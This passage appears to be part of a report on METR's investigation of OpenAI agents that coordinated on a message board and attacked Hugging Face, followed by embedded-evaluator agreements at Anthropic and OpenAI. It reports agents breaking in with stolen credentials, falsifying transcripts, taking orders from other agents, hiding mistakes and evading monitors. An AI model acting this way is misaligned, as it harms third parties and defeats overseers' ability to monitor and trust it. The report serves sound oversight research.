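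For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some duplicated earlier ones, so the total came to about 1,300. The investigators could now trace almost any message to its author, work out the order of events and follow the large projects from start to finish. They learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their transcripts, which an earlier search had missed. They also learned that a word that appeared all over the board, which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was part of the chief coordinator's name.

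If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, METR would have had to publish without knowing about the falsified transcripts or how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. The small sample of messages did much to prevent this because it let both sides quantify how much was missing. Over the three visits, the investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

### Using AI agents to read the transcripts

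To read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 a day. Most of the transcripts arrived for the last visit, when the load was closer to 200 a day for each investigator (1,196 transcripts over 6 investigator-days). Many were several million tokens long. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at one million tokens each, 72 transcripts would have taken 3,600 hours to read.

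The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These AI analysts searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving humans or helping other agents with no benefit to themselves. They rated the examples they found and wrote summaries, which ran to well over a thousand pages. The investigators themselves read a selection of the examples and many of the board's messages.

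The speed of this work depended on OpenAI's rate limits. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, or 6.5 billion in total, 12 searches of the full set would have taken 32.5 hours at the original limit of 40 million tokens a minute. That is most of a two-day visit. At the limit of 400 million that OpenAI allowed on the third visit, the same searches would have taken a little over three hours.

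METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. That is about $300 per transcript, and 400 times the maximum OpenAI usually gives a researcher through its access programme. Even if OpenAI had published every transcript, few outsiders could have afforded to analyse them in the same way.

The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a lot of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no human could have covered the material in six days.

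The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since other agents had approved it. Anthropic has reported a similar weakness in its own monitoring. One of its new monitors would have missed a break-in by Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the target was simulated.

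GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, if the term can apply to a model. Copies of it had taken part in the attack and had cooperated with other agents in activity they recognised as unwanted. An analyst could have protected them by leaving out the worst examples. The investigators found no case of an analyst lying, but they were not confident that they would have detected one.

This affects some findings more than others. The investigators counted messages by matching patterns in the text, which anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts, but so many agents posted about the attack that a large error seems unlikely. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less reliable, because it rests on an AI analyst's report that it found little, and a biased or careless analyst would have reported the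 same.

A second model from a different developer could have searched the same transcripts as a check. OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential records to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### How complete the records were

On the third visit, the investigators repeated their check with a new random sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out files. An AI analyst searched the transcripts for the exact action that produced each message.

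Even if the investigators had traced all 100 messages to agents in the data, they could have said with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than about 3 per cent of all messages came from missing agents. If a share *m* of all messages came from missing agents, the chance of tracing all 100 would be (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 0.03.

The analyst traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact action, matched six more to an agent in the data without finding the action, and could not trace the last one. With one miss in 100, the upper limit rises from 3 per cent to about 4.7 per cent. METR believes that the agents in its data were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is reasonable as a best estimate, but the sample alone supports only slightly more than 95 per cent.

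The transcripts of those agents also had gaps, mostly because some runs had been reset or cut short. If a message counts as covered only when the data include the action that produced it, seven of the 100 messages were missing, and the upper limit on the missing share is about 13 per cent. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90 per cent of the activity. The table in its appendix lists 101 messages instead of 100, so one of the counts must be wrong, but this hardly changes the figures.

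Gaps of this size make little difference to the conclusion that hundreds of agents took part, but they matter more for rare events. If a single agent did something much worse than the rest, there would be a one in 20 chance that it fell within a 5 per cent gap. The check also covered only the main message board, while agents also passed information through other parts of the software store and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the messages sent through the store. METR's understanding was consistent with this, but it did not examine the figure carefully.

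Transcripts can also be inaccurate. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent had falsified the record of one or more of its tool calls, so the result shown was not what the command had produced. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways.

All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have waited and then returned a certain word instead immediately returned a different one. Skilful falsifications would be harder to spot, so the crude ones may not be typical. METR argues that agents would probably have progressed from crude tests to skilful ones in stages, and it found no intermediate cases. The agents also showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, where they discussed these experiments openly.

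OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran the software store, which could have let them delete or edit messages. The investigators saw agents try and fail to do this earlier in the month. They thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the board in a way that mattered, but they had no transcripts from 14 to 19 July to check.

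### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the investigation's period, from 26 June, when it says an agent first gained administrator access to the software store, to 13 July. Almost all the data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that agents continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The agreement did not cover either subject, or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat.

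These limits excluded some obvious questions. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused the software store to fail. OpenAI investigated, worked on the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the store with a fresh copy on 6 July, erasing the old store's messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and the first runs in the data began at about 21:00 UTC that day. By 17:00 on 8 July, agents were communicating through the new store. The investigators had agreed not to ask why OpenAI did not notice this for the rest of that week.

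The investigators also could not run the model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. They could therefore read what the agents had done, but could not change one condition to see whether the behaviour changed, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents. Such an experiment could have shown whether these agents would have attacked Hugging Face if their tasks had been possible, or if they had never found the message board.

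OpenAI had the right to redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private version of the report, and the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also removed details about the transcripts' length and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR could not say this of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Anthropic redacted more heavily.

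### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics argued that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the period, supplied the data and computing, and kept the power to redact the report. It could also decline to invite the same people after the next incident. One critic wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Others thought three people were far too few, or objected to the use of a model that had been involved in the attack.

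The critic also made a more specific complaint about how the agents' cooperation began. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July, in which an agent discovered a message board that others were already using. The critic argued that they should then have asked OpenAI to extend the dates and, if it refused, withdrawn or at least protested in public.

The investigators had disclosed in their report nearly all the facts behind these objections, including who set the dates, who supplied the computing, what they could not see, what OpenAI redacted and which model did the analysis. OpenAI extended their access twice, raised their rate limits and gave them data that exposed the weakness of OpenAI's first selection. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent for outside investigations.

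The investigators also admitted that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. This pressure was not written into their agreement with OpenAI. They still stand by their conclusions.

Disclosure helps readers decide which parts of an investigation to rely on, though it does not make the investigation independent. The account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July is fairly strong, because the investigators had most of the records, tested how complete they were, and published facts that embarrass OpenAI, such as the agents' return to the software store within a day of the restart. Their report is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI handled the incident well. They did not examine that question, so the absence of criticism does not imply approval.

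### METR's proposal for incident investigations

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how such investigations should work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR also wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely. The access OpenAI granted covered only part of what the proposal asks for.

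| METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could query GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| Read complete transcripts, or use the environments to reconstruct events | Had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for 7 to 13 July |
| Interview staff | Spoke in depth with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Not covered |
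| Remove parts of the training data to see how behaviour changes | Not covered |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Spent six days on site |

The proposal differs most from the agreement with OpenAI on causes. It covers whether an incident is part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught them to behave this way. The agreement excluded all three questions. The first was somewhat urgent, since METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, as The Decoder notes.

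Remedies are hard to judge without knowing what caused the behaviour. If the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because their tasks were impossible, OpenAI could fix the test. But if training had taught them to put the board's requests above their instructions, the same behaviour could appear in a test with no impossible tasks. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had sometimes collaborated with others during training, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. The investigators could not follow this up because it was out of scope.

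METR's proposal allows for narrower early investigations that establish basic facts quickly, and what happened at OpenAI fits this description. The public had a detailed account about six weeks after the attack. But the proposal treats such an account as a first step, and OpenAI's agreement did not provide for any further investigation.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's report drew in part on the investigators' findings, but they did not see it before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. The investigators relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the break-in. Readers therefore can't treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation. OpenAI's report also describes improvements to its monitoring, but the investigators had also agreed not to assess how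 well those work.

The outside investigation changed the explanation of the agents' motive. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they had a way to produce the flags. A company that accepted OpenAI's explanation might respond by securing its answer keys, but agents like these would still have a reason to attack.

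Hugging Face's records are a more independent source because OpenAI did not produce them. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Such records can show what happened on the victim's servers even if an agent has falsified its own transcript, but not what the agents wrote to each other on OpenAI's side or why they attacked. Comparing the records with the agents' transcripts is the best check on either, and the investigators did this in at least one case. Hugging Face says it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access then.

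### METR's investigation of Anthropic's agents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The organisations had not detected the activity, according to The Record. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the test machines connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access.

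Anthropic then signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The terms are broader than OpenAI's in several ways. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

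The agreement led to the discovery of a fourth incident before METR reported anything. Anthropic had found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a set that this search had missed, which included the fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

METR does not appear to have published any findings about these incidents by early November 2026. Its 5 November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. The only conclusions available so far are Anthropic's. The company says that each run involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. It attributes the break-ins to recklessness and biased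 reasoning, saying that the models tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet. It could not identify a single root cause in its training.

Anthropic has already revised its account once. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their targets were part of a simulation. It later reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points, giving the model clearer evidence that the environment was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

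The investigators at OpenAI could not run experiments like these on the main model. The experiments also give a reason for some caution about the OpenAI report's account of the agents' motives, which relies heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

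## Evaluators with standing access inside AI companies

The investigators at OpenAI began work more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and they spent much of their six days finding out which records existed. An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside a company with continuing access to its internal systems, could start as soon as an incident was discovered. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to their training, testing and deployment of models, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since reached agreements with evaluators, though on very different terms.

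### Why a test of the finished model comes too late

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It made its case for embedding on 29 September in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, shortly before its release. Apollo considers this insufficient because:

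- some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally, for example if the model sabotages the training of its successor;
- many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour;
- models may recognise tests and behave better in them.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the point about timing, because most of the attackers were copies of an unreleased model, which a test held just before release would not have covered. Misbehaviour can also appear during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had left instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes from users, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

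But evaluators can test earlier checkpoints without being embedded, as Apollo had done. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July 2026, that included pre-release checkpoints. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Two days later, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol running without their usual filters against hacking took part in the attack. Apollo's finding may still be right, since it was relative to other models and concerned scheming, whereas the attackers discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought. Foreseeing the attack would have required examining how OpenAI was running its agents as well as the model.

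A pilot inside OpenAI provides the best evidence that procedures matter. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Testing a model alone could not have revealed this. Two people found it in three weeks, so a short visit can be enough to find faults in a system's current state. The argument for staying longer is that the system keeps changing. OpenAI was expanding it during the pilot and has since reported repairs that METR and Redwood have not verified.

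There is good evidence that models notice tests, but how much this matters depends on how often they do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, gave rates of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for experimental models in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). He also reported that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness. Suppose a model does something forbidden in 5 per cent of the runs it believes are real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, an evaluator will measure a rate of 4 per cent, close to the true one. If it recognises 95 per cent, she will measure 0.25 per cent, and will have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no forbidden behaviour in 400 runs.

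A model may recognise an embedded evaluator's tests too. But she can also read records of ordinary internal work, which the model had less reason to take for a test. With white-box access, she can look inside the model for signs of evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) considers such access necessary for dealing with evaluation awareness. Awareness does not always improve behaviour. The agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face partly because they knew they were in a test.

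Apollo Research claims that embedded evaluators are necessary but does not claim that they would be enough. OpenAI's staff had more access than any evaluator and still missed the agents' message board for days. Apollo concedes that developers understand their training runs far better than outsiders can. It expects outsiders to contribute specialised skill in detecting scheming and to spread their effort over several developers, which works only if outside review becomes normal. Apollo has an interest in that outcome, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument.

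### The case for narrower access

An evaluator that works with several developers can also pass one developer's secrets to another. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and AI companies worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, as Reuters reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the information behind the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

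Evaluators also have information to protect, because a developer that can read their unpublished test questions can train its model to answer them, which makes the test worthless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore treat privacy as something both sides need. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise discuss technical safeguards that would protect both evaluators and the developer's data when outsiders test a model remotely.

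Such concerns are often a better reason to limit what evaluators take away than what they see. During the summer pilot, OpenAI accompanied the two researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. Such measures make it much harder to steal a model's weights or copy transcripts, but a new training method may fit into two sentences, and an evaluator who later joins a competitor will still remember it. Companies therefore have a reasonable case for withholding a few valuable technical secrets even from people they trust.

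Judging a risk may require information that a company wants to keep secret. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this leads to disputes and redactions. Apollo argues that an outsider can examine the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. This protects the secret, but readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

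On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, Reuters reports. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

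Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. UA.News lists customer data, privileged information and architecture as things Anthropic can have removed from a report, while Reuters lists the same three as things METR cannot see. If UA.News is right and its list is complete, Anthropic could not remove a finding just because a competitor would find it useful.

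METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights, along with employee-like access.

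SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face. An evaluator's tier matters to readers because if a lowest-tier evaluator publishes no criticism, it may have found nothing to criticise, or Anthropic may have withheld approval to publish.

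Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects to the size of METR's team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. He has a point about volume, since Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts when it searched for further break-ins by its models. Six people who each read 100 transcripts a day for 250 working days would read 150,000, or 0.03 per cent of that total. The team can investigate carefully chosen questions, but it will depend on AI analysts for anything close to full coverage.

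### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards while OpenAI trains models and uses them internally. Depending on the question, assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

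Apollo will ask whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. At first they will receive selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. They will also get the tools and computing power to run their own tests. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which staff Apollo can speak with.

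The work centres on four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine their developers' controls;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claims closely follow those that Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposed six weeks earlier, but the earlier version of the last claim required subversive reasoning to be "detected". The new wording may require less of OpenAI, because if a monitor doesn't cover some of the agents, their reasoning is still detectable even though nobody detects it.

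The claim about internal use will be hard to establish because it covers every run, and a single attempt at subversion would refute it. If OpenAI's models had made a million runs and Apollo found no attempts in a random sample of 10,000, Apollo could say with 95 per cent confidence only that there were fewer than about 300 attempts in the million.

METR's main task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can sample checkpoints, records of the attempts, and the results of OpenAI's monitoring. Within the access and resources agreed with OpenAI, it sets its own priorities and can run experiments to draw out misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. The two organisations have also agreed in principle to another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

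Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check alignment after the main phase of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce can access only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Its researchers will analyse models during training and help find the causes of unwanted behaviour. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also publish findings. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog cited earlier as thezvi, thinks this looks much like contract work. That seems fair, because helping a company repair its models, though useful for safety, is a different job from telling the public whether the company's claims are true.

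Apollo's four months appear to be the only published duration. If all six people work full time, they will have about 100 person-weeks, compared with fewer than four person-weeks on site for the Hugging Face investigation. The extra time may matter more than any single item on the list of materials, given how much the investigators at OpenAI discovered only on their third visit.

### What Apollo can report from employees

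Apollo will publish two reports, one about training incentives and one about tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and what it could not assess.

Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

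Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team threw away 30 runs in which agents had worked together to disable a monitor. If Apollo has access to logs of those runs, it can confirm and publish the story. If the team deleted the logs, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation. Without it, readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something relevant to the conclusion, but not what the engineer had said.

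The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken or describe a plan that the company later dropped, and the company should have a chance to correct such errors. But a right to keep an employee's account out of the record goes further than a right to correct errors. OpenAI has the most control over what Apollo can report when an employee's word is the only evidence that survives.

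OpenAI can also affect which employees speak at all. If someone OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore could not talk to Apollo in any depth about a problem her managers had ignored without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

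### The terms compared

| | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: the first four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A set question for each assessor; for METR, one training run and a planned test of monitors |
| Data | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see, without customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Material chosen for each question; OpenAI can withhold some of it from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
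| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo and Transluce may speak to approved staff; Apollo can ask for others |
| Experiments | Tools comparable to those of the risk teams | Apollo gets computing power for its own tests; METR can run experiments within agreed limits |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
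| Right to publish | No company veto | Assessors can publish after redaction; Apollo also needs attestation or independent proof for what employees tell it |

OpenAI's agreements are more explicit about experiments and bring in more kinds of expertise. Anthropic's agreement gives METR more freedom to follow an unexpected lead, because METR does not have to tie it to a question the company set in advance. This freedom is particularly important for studying groups of agents, whose failures often begin somewhere nobody was testing.

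### Reconstructing and rerunning an interaction between agents

If hundreds of agents inside one of these companies start to coordinate, as they did at OpenAI in July, evaluators need the records of the whole group to reconstruct what happened. They also need the models, the original set-up and enough computing power to rerun it.

METR could probably reconstruct such an event at Anthropic if the agents were doing internal work, since access like that of the risk teams should include the logs. It could not if the agents belonged to customers, because it cannot see customer data. The ban on seeing the model's architecture matters less here, because running a model doesn't require knowing how it was designed. Whether METR could launch hundreds of agents depends on its computing budget as well as its permissions.

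METR's view of exchanges between agents at OpenAI depends heavily on how it samples the transcripts. It sees both sides of a two-agent exchange only if both transcripts are in the sample. If it drew 10 per cent of the transcripts at random, it would have both sides of only 1 per cent of two-agent exchanges (0.1²) and all sides of 0.1 per cent of three-agent exchanges (0.1³). With 30 per cent, it would have both sides of 9 per cent of two-agent exchanges. METR could avoid this problem by using the random sample to find suspicious cases and then asking for the transcripts of every agent involved.

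An event like the July attack, which began in a cybersecurity test, would still fall outside METR's alignment assessment unless it was connected to the selected training run. Within that run, METR could take a checkpoint and try the same situation again with one condition changed, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do.

Apollo's access to checkpoints and computing would also let it rerun experiments, but it investigates subversion of the developer, so agents that fixed prices with each other while obeying every company control might fall outside its scope. Goodfire could look inside models for signals that agents hide in ordinary text, and Transluce could report whether OpenAI's alignment tests cover groups of agents at all.

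A rerun also depends on records of the original set-up. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", so that months later an evaluator can tell whether a faulty configuration affected a given run. With standing access, an evaluator already on site in July could have asked for a copy of the old software store before OpenAI erased its messages, if somebody had told her about the plan.

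The results would be hard to interpret even with complete records. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools for searching large numbers of transcripts are unreliable and need evaluation themselves. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation. Embedded evaluators can account for some of this variation by repeating experiments many times, which is a reason to judge an agreement partly by the computing power it provides.

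Outsiders will not be able to repeat embedded evaluators' work. In Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that trust in an evaluation depends largely on whether others can reproduce it and have the necessary access to the model. A second embedded team, however, could repeat the first team's most important experiments. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators and researchers, calls for each company to have several evaluators who are free to report where their conclusions differ.

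### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both pledged on 12 September to give evaluators access to their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic described access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Altman also promised "employee-like access".

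The companies initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones reports that, in its proposal for alignment assessments, METR said evaluators would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

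Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to both the pledge and the proposal, apart from the excluded categories. The agreement's value will depend on how narrowly Anthropic interprets its right to redact. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access, so only one team of six so far has access close to what was pledged.

OpenAI's agreements differ more from what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the four assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In an investigation of agents, those messages could show when someone first noticed a problem and what they thought it was.

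Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." By then, OpenAI had fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He may bear a grudge, but few people know better what outside investigators at OpenAI needed. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, but agrees that the terms do not meet Altman's promise.

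OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its announcement acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI links the agreements to the White House accord it signed in September. That accord asks only for independent assessment, so OpenAI may well have met its terms.

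The critics are right about the phrase "employee-like access", since an employee does not usually need the company's permission to have a substantive conversation with a colleague. But Apollo and METR could still produce important findings under the agreements, because they can examine unreleased models and run their own experiments. The phrase describes how broad their access is, and answering a narrow question sometimes depends more on how deep it is.

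### The first published results

Neither METR's embedded team at Anthropic nor OpenAI's four assessors appear to have published findings under these agreements by late November 2026. Results from two earlier arrangements give some idea of what to expect.

The summer pilot at OpenAI produced a 61-page internal report. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information, which they could not disclose themselves. They expected more transparency in future. Readers of the summary know that serious holes existed but cannot judge how easy they were to exploit or whether OpenAI has closed them.

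METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, published on 5 November, came from a larger exercise. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

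Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from that study, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger. The argument has some force, but it would justify removing the evidence for almost any finding about dangerous progress.

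McCandlish says this work began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The programme's first report will therefore show whether the October terms are narrower in practice. If Anthropic removes the same kind of evidence again, the change from "any non-public information" to defined categories will have made little difference.

Redactions did not prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Readers could not have learned from Anthropic's report alone that a well-informed outsider disputed the company's position.

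### Google, Meta and xAI

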